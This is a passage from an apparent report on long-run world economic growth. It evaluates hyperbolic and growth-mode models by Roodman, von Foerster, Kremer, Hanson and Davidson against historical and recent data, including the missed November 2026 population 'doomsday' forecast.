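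φ ≈ 2B − 1 / (2B)

The preferred estimate of B gives a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This is close to zero, so there is no clear evidence that ideas have become harder to find over twelve thousand years.

Roodman got a very different φ, about −3, when he adapted the methods of the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues to US data from 1930 to 2015. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the return on a given investment to an eighth. He points out that growth can still accelerate, because a growing economy can keep spending more on research. In the example economy he simulates, output remains unstable as long as φ is above −9.

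But it would make the acceleration much slower. Putting −3 into Roodman's formula gives a B of about 0.15 instead of 0.55. An economy growing at 3% a year would then be about 220 years from explosion instead of 61. Even this slower projection assumes that output can still increase every input, including labour.

### Why near-certainty in the model is not near-certainty about the world

In the preferred fit, the probability that output never explodes, starting from 2019 GWP, is about 10^−69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make explosion possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

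In this model, growth slows to zero only where losses cancel out reinvestment. With the preferred estimates, this happens at a GWP of about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of world output in 2019. To avoid explosion, the economy would need enough bad luck to shrink by about that factor, so that the constant losses could take over. The probability of avoiding explosion is so small, at 10^−69, because it is essentially the probability of such a collapse.

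The fitted model doesn't allow steady growth forever, so this figure isn't the probability that growth stays near 3%. Shocks can change the level of output but not s, B or the rest of the equation. The model assigns no probability to a change in the equation itself, which would happen if, for example, rich societies stopped turning extra output into extra people.

Roodman says in a note to his post that his graph of simulated paths covers random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not uncertainty about the correct structure of the model. That omitted uncertainty is much larger than the rest. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that the equation will keep holding this century, a probability which can't be estimated from the model itself. Under the equation, the chance of no explosion is 10^−69, so it contributes about 20 percentage points to her probability of explosive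 growth. If that chance were 1% instead, the contribution would fall only to 19.8 points.

### What the prediction of infinity might mean

Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in taking an infinity as a sign that a model no longer works, because a factor that could safely be left out before has become important.

Roodman considers what the model may leave out. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly, but real inventions take time to develop and adopt. A model that moves in discrete steps never reaches infinity. Roodman thinks this correction changes less than one might hope, since output could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. The fuller model also fixes the share of output that goes into each input, although people would surely change how they invest as the world changed so fast. It also leaves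 out the limits on usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

He concludes more broadly that economies of this kind are unstable. He demonstrates this by simulating an economy with four inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. Population starts at 1 and the other three inputs each start at 0.03117. The economy nearly stagnates for a long time, then takes off and explodes around the year 1800, because he chose the starting values to produce that date. If those three inputs start at 0.03107 instead, about 0.3% lower, the economy never takes off and slowly decays.

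He then adds natural resources that people can use up. They start out plentiful and regenerate at 0.1% a year, while each unit of output destroys 0.01 units of them. At first the slow increase in resources helps, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. But as output surges, it consumes resources much faster than they can recover. The stock plunges and output falls to zero.

The simulation shows that a model can have accelerating growth without ending in infinity, so the infinities in simpler versions are not a good reason to reject all such models. It gives a much weaker reason to expect collapse, because Roodman picked the depletion rate for illustration and did not estimate it from history. His equations also make collapse hard to avoid, since output is impossible without resources and nobody in the model can learn to use less of them. He says he hopes the scenario is unrealistic,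 partly because people respond to changing circumstances.

Roodman takes the infinities as a hint that the world economy tends to diverge from any steady path and could spike or plunge. He has more evidence for a spike, because he estimated the tendency to accelerate from twelve thousand years of rough data, while the tendency to collapse comes from an assumption he added afterwards.

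## How well have such curves predicted later data?

A close fit to the past is weak evidence when the equation is flexible and the ancient figures are partly guesswork. A better test is to fit a curve to the data available at some date and compare its projection with what happened next. The best-known projection of this kind reached its end date in November 2026.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

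Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out those that seemed to copy one another. Most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food and space. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted the curve

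population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Because the power is close to one, population roughly doubles each time the years left halve. The power corresponds to a scale exponent of about 1.01, nearly twice Roodman's estimate for population.

Von Foerster's fit had world population becoming infinite in mid-November 2026 (2026.87), give or take 5.5 years. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

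The table compares their curve with the population figures in Roodman's series. The last figure, for late 2026, comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −4% |
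| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | +59% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | +205% |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | |

Von Foerster's curve was too low for three decades, and the actual population fell behind it only from about 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that the curve was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts.

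But the pattern had broken much earlier. Roodman reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The curve implied growth of only 1.7% in 1968, rising every year after that. In Roodman's population figures, actual growth fell below the curve's rate in about 1974. By then the population was so far above the curve that the curve took almost twenty years to catch up, and its totals still looked good until then. A curve's failure can therefore be seen sooner in growth rates than in totals.

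Von Foerster and his co-authors had been confident partly because the date seemed stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. However, they measured these errors against their own predicted date, so the figures show only that the fitted date had stabilized. Newer data don't support even that conclusion. When Yakovenko fitted a similar accelerating curve to population before 1700, it reached infinity in 3130 and implied about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number.

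They also took comfort from having to project only 4% beyond their last data point, which is true if one counts years from the time of Christ. But their curve rises from 2.7 billion people to infinity within that 4%.

Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect population to become infinite. Their forecast was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that critics overlook how tongue-in-cheek it was. Von Foerster's team also discussed how to hold population steady, which they thought would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly below half that level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Making the forecast conditional on continued growth does not make the method more reliable, because every extrapolation of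 a fitted curve assumes that the old pattern will continue.

### Later fits to population

By 2000 the population was well below the 1960 curve, so anyone who fitted the data again had to choose a later date, a different exponent or a different equation. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette kept the equation. In their 2001 paper, as Yakovenko reports, they tried explosion years of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found best-fitting exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, compared with 0.99 in the 1960 formula. All three versions fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well because a higher exponent can offset a later date, so two thousand years of population estimates were not enough to determine the date to within twenty years.

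Yakovenko changed the equation. He plotted one divided by population, which falls in a straight line on a hyperbolic curve with an exponent of one and hits zero in the explosion year. From about 1800 to 2000 the data lie close to a line that points to 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. His new formula is approximately

population = 263 billion / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

For dates long before 2030, the 32 in the formula makes little difference, and the result is close to the old hyperbolic curve. Near 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the formula gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

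This formula fits three centuries of data well, but its shape forces the peak to come in the old explosion year and the decline to mirror the rise. In 1996, Sergei Kapitza had modified the same kind of curve so that population levels off instead of falling. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it doesn't fit the recent data, but neither formula includes anything about births or deaths to explain why population would level off or fall.

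Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. World population in late 2026 is 8.3 billion, above his maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. His formula also implies that growth should already have slowed to about 0.3% a year. The UN's latest projection, reported in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), has population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084.

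### Roodman's test on later observations

Roodman tested his own model in a similar way, using GWP instead of population. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier observations, simulated 10,000 paths forward and recorded where the actual figure fell among them. For 1820, for example, he used data through 1700, and actual GWP was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths.

The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for 1870 already included the fast growth up to 1820 and the fit for 1913 included the growth up to 1870. Observations since 1960 have instead been low relative to the model's predictions. Roodman singles out the four from 1990 to 2019 as evidence that growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history.

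A sound model with random shocks would still make some large errors, since one observation in ten should be above the 90th percentile. These errors count against the model because they come in runs, as they did in his fit to the whole series, whereas the model treats successive shocks as independent. Under that assumption, the chance that three particular consecutive observations are all above the 90th percentile is one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run anywhere among the test's 14 observations, from 1600 to 2019, is about 1%. The six observations after 1960 were all low, and the chance of six in a row being even just below the median is one in 64.

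Because the errors come in runs, a forecaster could also have improved on the model by adjusting for its last error. For example, lowering the forecast for 2000 after the low figure for 1990 would have made it more accurate. Such predictable errors mean that the equation is missing something that lasts for decades. Changing the exponent would not fix this. A higher exponent would make the nineteenth century less unusual, but it would make recent growth look even slower by comparison.

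The two runs are not fully independent evidence, though. Once the fit includes the fast growth of the nineteenth century, it projects faster growth for the twentieth, which probably makes the later shortfall bigger. The test also can't assess the ancient part of the record, because fits for the earliest dates had too few observations and often failed. The fits became stable only around 1500.

### Dates that keep moving

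Roodman also reports what the model projects from data ending in 2000. On his own series, the exponent was 0.595 and the median explosion year was 2031; on De Long's, they were 0.517 and 2022.

The second date has passed without an explosion. This does not by itself refute the fit, because half of the simulated paths explode after the median date. But on most paths that explode soon after 2022, growth should have been far above normal by that year, and actual growth was not.

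The projected date of the explosion moved from 2031 in the 2000 fit to 2047, Roodman's median with data through 2019. The wait fell only from 31 years to 28, although output had doubled in the meantime. With the 2000 parameters, that doubling would have cut the wait to about 21 years. But growth had been slow for an economy of that size, so the new fit had a lower exponent and a longer wait.

The smooth hyperbolic curve, without random shocks, shows roughly how large the miss was. With an exponent of 0.595 and an explosion in 2031, output would have grown almost fivefold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The fivefold figure is calculated directly from the curve and is not a simulated median from Roodman's paper, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

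### Growth since 2019

Anyone can now run the same check on the 2047 projection, again using the smooth curve with an exponent of 0.55 rather than Roodman's simulations. In 2019, with 28 years left, the earlier formula implies that growth should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. By 2026, with 21 years left, growth should have reached 8.7%, and output should have been (28/21)^(1/0.55) times its 2019 level, or about 69% higher.

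The actual figures are much lower. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to the Associated Press's *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). In April, the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026) put growth in recent years at around 3.3%. Seven years at that rate would raise output by 26%, though the true increase is probably a little smaller because of the pandemic recession of 2020. Output is therefore about a quarter lower than the curve implies.

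Growth has not been rising towards the curve either. The recent rate is below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7%, an IMF figure reported in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). War in the Middle East and high oil prices explain part of the weakness in 2026. The IMF credits AI with supporting growth, and Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that investment in AI infrastructure was the main reason for the IMF's higher forecast. But the increase for 2026 was only 0.1 percentage points.

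Roodman's full model allows for a miss of this size. Its typical shocks of about 10% a year at today's scale add up to roughly 27% over seven years. Under his preferred estimates, GWP had about a one-in-six chance of being at or below its actual 2026 level. This is a weak defence of the model, because those shocks are far larger than the modern economy's swings have been.

The projection will become easier to test, because the smooth curve requires growth of 13% a year by 2033 and 30% by 2041. If growth is still near 3% in 2033, it will be hard to blame the shortfall on bad luck.

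### How much the misses can show

These failures count most against the dates and their stated margins of error. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years and Roodman's of 16 both assume that the equation keeps holding, but population had stopped following von Foerster's equation within about fifteen years of its publication. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to the difference between a median of 2047 and one of 2060 or 2080.

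These failed predictions are weaker evidence against the broader idea that growth might speed up again. Roodman's 14 test observations cover roughly two episodes, a fast century after 1820 and a slow period since 1960. The seven observations from 1960 to 2019 come from the same world economy under many of the same conditions, so they are far from seven independent failures. The population forecast isn't a separate case either, because falling birth rates slowed both population and total output.

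The long series also contains earlier slow periods that did not last. In Roodman's figures, GWP was the same in 500 CE as in 200 CE, and slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200. Someone who checked a hyperbolic curve in 1400 would have found two centuries without growth and might reasonably have rejected the curve, but output almost quadrupled by 1820. Roodman also says that history records other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation.

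The comparison with the medieval shortfall is limited because the medieval figures are rough and the plague, which killed a large share of Europe's people, was an obvious temporary shock. The recent shortfall has lasted about sixty years without a comparable disaster, while the world had more researchers and better communications than ever before. A lasting change is therefore more plausible now than it would have been in 1400. Whether the change is lasting depends on why growth fell below the curve, which the size of the forecast errors doesn't show.

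## Was the acceleration smooth, or a few separate jumps?

If world output followed a hyperbolic curve, its growth over the last twelve thousand years was one continuous process, which happened to run fast during the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The Slate Star Codex blog post *1960* (2019) illustrates this reading with a chart of the world economy's doubling time. The points fall close to a straight line that reaches zero early in the 21st century.

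Many economic historians think instead that growth stayed low for thousands of years, with good and bad centuries but no upward trend, until a particular change moved it to a much higher rate. Farming was one such change and industry was another.

Smooth acceleration and a few separate jumps are both consistent with very slow growth in 5000 BCE and fast growth in 1950. The two readings differ over the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, for which the data are poor. Growth should have risen gradually during that period if the acceleration was smooth, but need not have if it came in jumps.

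### Kremer's regression

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the smooth reading its theory. In his model, output depends on technology (A), population (p) and a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α

Here α is below one, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Kremer assumes, as Malthus did, that population growth keeps income near subsistence, so population can grow only as technology improves:

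population growth = technology growth / (1 − α)

He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is one person's research productivity. Together these assumptions give

population growth = g / (1 − α) × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with an exponent of exactly one.

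Kremer tested it on 37 growth rates between 1 million BCE and 1990. The best-fitting line was

population growth (% a year) ≈ 0.52 × population (billions)

The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the exponent from the data, the results ranged from 0.91 to 1.43.

Much of this fit comes from recent data. Only ten of the 37 growth rates exceed 0.5% a year, and all ten date from 1800 or later. A line through many tiny ancient rates and a few large modern ones will seem to fit well whatever happened in between. Kremer therefore also gave averages for long periods. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until 1 CE, and by 0.073% a year from 1 CE to 1600.

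Both readings predict the first increase, because it spans the start of farming. Only the smooth reading requires the doubling after 1 CE, and that doubling depends on a population estimate of 170 million for that year. If the true number were 255 million, well within HYDE's range, the two rates would be 0.042% and 0.048%, and the acceleration would nearly disappear.

Kremer's figures also imply that growth slowed within the period, from about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BCE to 0.04% in the first millennium CE. The population was more than three times as large at the start of the later millennium, so growth should have been faster if more people produce more ideas and ideas drive growth.

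### Five regions cut off from one another

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions and does not use growth rates. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If larger populations produce more ideas, the regions with more land, which started with more people, should have developed technology faster.

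By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had built cities and devised elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
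|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

If technology were unrelated to initial population, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order. Without Flinders Island, the chance would be 1 in 24.

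Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kremer knew the ranking before he tested it, and he cites an article in which Jared Diamond had already attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. Larger landmasses also tend to have more kinds of climate and more species to domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having more inventors.

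The model predicts the order of population densities better than their amounts. Its figure for the Americas is about a sixth of the estimated density. To match the Old World, Kremer also had to assume that population affects growth more than six times as strongly as in his regression. He suggests that errors in the starting population and differences in land quality might explain part of these discrepancies.

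Even if we accept the comparison, it supports a link between population and invention but gives little evidence about whether the acceleration was smooth. A region with more people might have been more likely to develop farming early, and then jumped ahead.

### Garfinkel's reanalysis

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little sign of the smooth trend in the pre-industrial period. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

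He ran a regression like Kremer's with a free exponent, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, the exponent was significantly below one but not significantly above zero, the value for exponential growth. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent became significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When he removed it, the exponent was again not significant until roughly the Industrial Revolution. That observation depends on the disputed population estimate for 5000 BCE.

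Garfinkel also pointed out that a regression on the full record can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. A hypothetical history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce an exponent significantly above zero.

Radiocarbon dates are a separate source of evidence from the population atlas. People leave behind bones and charcoal, so a period with more dated remains probably had more people, once researchers correct for the loss of older material. Garfinkel relied on published graphs for individual regions and did no statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs showed a large, concentrated burst of growth, and in many of them population then stayed flat or fell. The researchers who made the graphs often attributed the bursts to the start of intensive agriculture. Growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast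 as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE, so medieval growth rates may not have been new.

This evidence also has weaknesses. When people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, which could look like a change in population. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question. He also acknowledged that researchers might be calling farming "intensive" because it preceded a burst.

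The link between farming and faster growth is also uncertain. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. If that holds generally, farming allowed denser populations but didn't make them grow faster than foraging ones of the same period.

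Many regional bursts could also add up to a smooth world total, because they came at different times over several thousand years. When people at Abu Hureyra in Syria were cultivating cereals, almost everyone else still hunted and gathered, according to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, a chapter on early economies.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson models the jumps with an equation that describes world output as a series of economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A faster economy starts out too small to notice inside a slower one, and overall growth rises when the faster one becomes the larger of the two.

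The simplest form of the model adds exponential curves together. Hanson's May 2000 draft fits four of them to two million years of output with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The curve that becomes dominant in 1730, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious stage of history and seems only to smooth the transition to industrial growth.

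Hanson therefore preferred a version with three curves, combined as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy, y is the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over. At a = 1 the formula is a simple sum. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the transition to farming, which makes it sharp, and at 0.094 for the transition to industry, which makes it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
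|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

Because *a* is so low, the industrial transition hardly counts as a jump. In his formula, the growth rate takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate. So the model of separate modes also has the growth rate rising continuously over the period with the best data.

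Hanson's model has also overestimated growth. Its formula implies growth of about 5.7% in 2026, while the IMF's figures are a little over 3%. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used De Long's series with the adjustment for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800. Adding that to the IMF's figures still leaves growth well below 5.7%.

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones. Farming and industry each grew well over a hundred times faster than the mode before, and so did hunting if the earlier growth of animal brains counts as a mode. Applying those three speedups to industry gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

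The three figures agree closely, but they come from only three ratios, one of which compares world output with the size of brains. The forecast also changed with the model, from a doubling time between one month and four years in Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) to one of days by December 2000.

The date is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976. Hanson's other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. A separate essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), used an investment model and put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. Hanson also refitted his preferred model of the growth modes to data ending in 1900. It estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly but put the date when industry became dominant forty years too late,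 and he concluded that the model's timing was less reliable than its doubling times.

### What Garfinkel's critics disputed

Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, when the important question is whether B is above zero. Roodman's own estimate of B is only 0.55.

Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". It considerably weakens his regression result, because an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 is compatible with both steady exponential growth and strong acceleration. He later suggested that accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 would fit the smooth reading if the estimated exponent were not significantly below 0.5. His own estimate is borderline by that standard.

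Roodman also asked for an explicit model of the errors. He argued that any curve fits any history, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, if the analyst can dismiss every gap between the curve and the data as noise. A wrong curve can usually be detected because it is too high or too low for several data points in a row. Kremer had checked for such patterns, and Roodman thought that Garfinkel's invented history did not address those checks. Garfinkel accepted that he had never said what would count as confirmation, but with data this bad, he would give little weight to any result that depended on the choice of statistical method.

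The smooth models do not do well on Roodman's test either. The Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and lower when they resemble each other. It is 1.10 for Kremer's full sample, or 0.84 with his weights. Kremer suspected a break in 200 BCE. The errors in Roodman's preferred fit also come in runs.

Christiano objected mainly that Hanson's three-exponential model has eight parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three. Extra parameters should improve a model's fit even if the model is wrong, and because each could take many values, any particular version of the model starts out less probable. Christiano thought people took Hanson's model seriously only because of a folk belief in distinct revolutions, and that this belief deserved as much suspicion as the ancient population figures. Garfinkel agreed that this was a fair point, but he thought growth before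 industry was more likely to have been irregular, with a rough upper limit, than exponential.

Roodman also objected that nobody had offered a simple theory of how one growth mode leads to the next. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that every revolution was already under way 12,000 years ago. An industrial economy that doubles every 15 years is a hundred times smaller a century earlier, so in 1000 CE it would have produced far less than a cent's worth of goods a year. This is a good reason to reject the literal equation, but not the idea of jumps. Garfinkel pointed to growth models in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level.

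### The case from economic history

Garfinkel leaned towards jumps, mostly because of evidence from outside the growth series. Most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked. In Garfinkel's summary of Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, which limited how much anyone could produce.

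The location of the revolution is also hard to explain with a theory based on population. China had something like thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, yet historians think its technology was progressing very little. Kremer's partial answer is that population should predict invention only among regions with no contact, since countries in contact can use each other's ideas. That explains why a small country can be rich, but not why so many of the key inventions came from Britain.

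Christiano replied that a long list of differences between farming and industrial economies makes a jump harder to explain, because something must have changed them all at once. If they had changed at different times, he argued, growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel said one can believe they changed together, within a few centuries, without knowing why.

They also disagreed about China's rapid population growth after 1700, which Christiano had taken as a sign of acceleration outside Europe. Garfinkel attributed it largely to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. Christiano agreed that the surge sounded like a blip, but still thought China would have had a good chance of growing and innovating rapidly again within 500 years.

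By the end, the participants were closer to agreement than when they started. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating before industrialization. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because growth up to 1820 was unexpected under his own model, and he put "significant weight" on all the episodes being in the past. Garfinkel said the two readings were at least comparably plausible, and that the jump reading was not necessarily much more plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, part of a series arguing that this could be the most important century, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration.

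### What each reading implies for a prior

The smooth reading gives a forecaster a cause for the acceleration, which is scale, and a formula for the date of explosive growth. Because it is so specific, it loses credibility when growth fails to rise. A comment on Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth has fallen from about 6% to 3.5%.

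The same slowdown is much weaker evidence against the view that growth accelerated in a few separate jumps, because that view allows for long periods of steady growth between them. For the same reason, 150 years of 2% growth at the frontier is only weak evidence that no further jump is coming.

Jumps are much harder to forecast. Assume that they arrive at random and that there have been two since 10,000 BCE, farming and industry. A simple estimate of the chance of another by 2100 then depends heavily on whether the forecaster measures the time between jumps in years or in doublings of output. The table assumes 3% growth until 2100, and its ranges cover only the uncertainty that comes from having so few past jumps.

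| Unit of time | Past record | Chance of another jump by 2100 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2 jumps in 12,000 years | 1% | 0.1% to 4% |
| Doublings of GWP | 2 jumps in 15.5 doublings | 33% | 5% to 77% |

Counting doublings makes sense if revolutions depend on the size of the economy or the number of people looking for new methods, and counting years does if they depend on accidents, such as the location of coal or the discovery of a new continent. Two revolutions are too few to tell which is right. Christiano prefers doublings, though he adds that decades of slow growth should raise the probability that slow growth will continue.

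Garfinkel thinks that someone convinced of the jump reading should put the chance of at least one more jump at over 50%, but he doesn't say when it would happen. Roodman doubts that choosing between the smooth and jump readings should change the forecast much. If each growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last, as Hanson's are, a few more would follow so quickly that growth would again appear to run to infinity. That assumes the jumps continue, and the two or three past jumps aren't evidence that they must. Someone who thinks industry removed a particular barrier, such as dependence on plants for energy, would need to know whether AI removes another of similar importance, which can't be determined from the history of output.

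## Did falling birth rates end the acceleration?

Davidson attributes the missing acceleration to falling birth rates. In about 1880, population in developed countries stopped being accumulable, meaning that extra output no longer led to extra people. Birth rates fell even as incomes kept rising, a change called the demographic transition, so the extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

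Roodman's curve assumes that more output still leads to more people, so Davidson thinks forecasters should not extend it past the date when that stopped being true. On this view, the shortfall since then would be weak evidence about how well the curve describes earlier centuries, and the curve's explosion date would be a poor guide to this century.

### Why capital and ideas were not enough

People still reinvest output in machines and research, so capital and technology remain accumulable. One might expect these two inputs to keep growth accelerating without any help from population. A simplified version of Roodman's model, which Davidson sets out in an appendix, shows why they might fail to:

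output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.5 × W^0.1

Here A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and W is a fixed amount of land. If technology doubles, output doubles at first, and the extra output then pays for more capital. Before the demographic transition, the extra output also supported more people. Output ends up 2^10, or about 1,000, times its old level if capital and population both grow in step with it, but only about 3.2 times if capital alone does.

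The next doubling of technology will probably take more output than the last. In this model, research uses a share of output, and each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as much as the one before, where φ again measures how existing technology affects the ease of finding more. Roodman puts φ at −3 for the modern United States, which makes the multiple 16. An economy with 1,000 times the output completes the next doubling faster than the last. An economy with 3.2 times the output takes longer, so growth slows unless population grows for some other reason.

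The factor of 1,000 is so large because land counts for only a tenth of production. If land counted for a third, as it might in a farming economy, the factor would be eight, and growth could have accelerated only if ideas were easier to find then than they are now.

Davidson summarizes the argument as saying that capital and technology alone do not have increasing returns. This is imprecise, since doubling both would still multiply output by 2.6. Growth stops accelerating because the extra output no longer offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The demographic explanation therefore depends on ideas getting harder to find, which Davidson treats as a rival explanation.

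### Fertility inside the growth models

Other economists had already built the fall in fertility into models of the whole historical record. In a 2001 model by Charles Jones, output depends on technology, labour and land, and new technology depends on existing technology and the number of people doing research. Population growth first rises with income and then falls, because very poor people raise more surviving children when their income goes up, but beyond a certain income people have fewer.

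This shape divides history into two phases. While incomes are low, the feedback loop between ideas and population operates. In a simple version of the model, growth accelerates in this phase if

labour's exponent > 1 − 1 / (1 − φ)

Jones used a φ of 0.5, at which any positive exponent is large enough. With a modern estimate of −2.1, the exponent would have to be above about two-thirds. Once incomes are high, extra output no longer speeds up population growth. Population and income per person then each grow at a steady rate.

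In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, faster technological progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Lower birth rates eventually slow research, and technological progress with it. Education then becomes less valuable, and birth rates recover. This feedback keeps growth near a steady rate. Davidson doubts that it will do so in future, because the United Nations expects fertility to keep falling.

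These models show that one mechanism could have produced both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. They are weaker evidence that it did, because the modelers already knew that fertility had fallen and added an equation to reproduce the fall. Davidson himself warns against trusting such complicated models too far.

### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

After fertility falls, Jones's economy behaves like a semi-endogenous growth model, a type he introduced in 1995. In these models research drives technological progress, but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth in income per person needs a growing number of researchers. In the simplest version,

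technology growth = δ × researchers / A^(1−φ)

where δ is the productivity of research. If φ is below one, the denominator rises as technology improves, and a fixed number of researchers achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains. Growth stays constant only if the number of researchers rises as fast as the denominator. In the long run, therefore,

technology growth = growth in researchers / (1 − φ)

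Capital strengthens the effect because people invest more as technology improves. If capital's share of income is 40%, income per person grows about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as fast as technology.

Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues supplied the most widely used estimate of φ. They compared US productivity growth over about eighty years with research effort, which they measured by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Their figures imply a φ of −2.1. Roodman's −3 comes from similar data, but Roodman divided the spending by consumer prices, because research in his model uses output instead of workers. With Bloom's figure, the result is

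growth in income per person = 0.54 × growth in researchers

Income growth of 2% a year thus requires the number of researchers to grow by 3.7% a year, or to double every 19 years.

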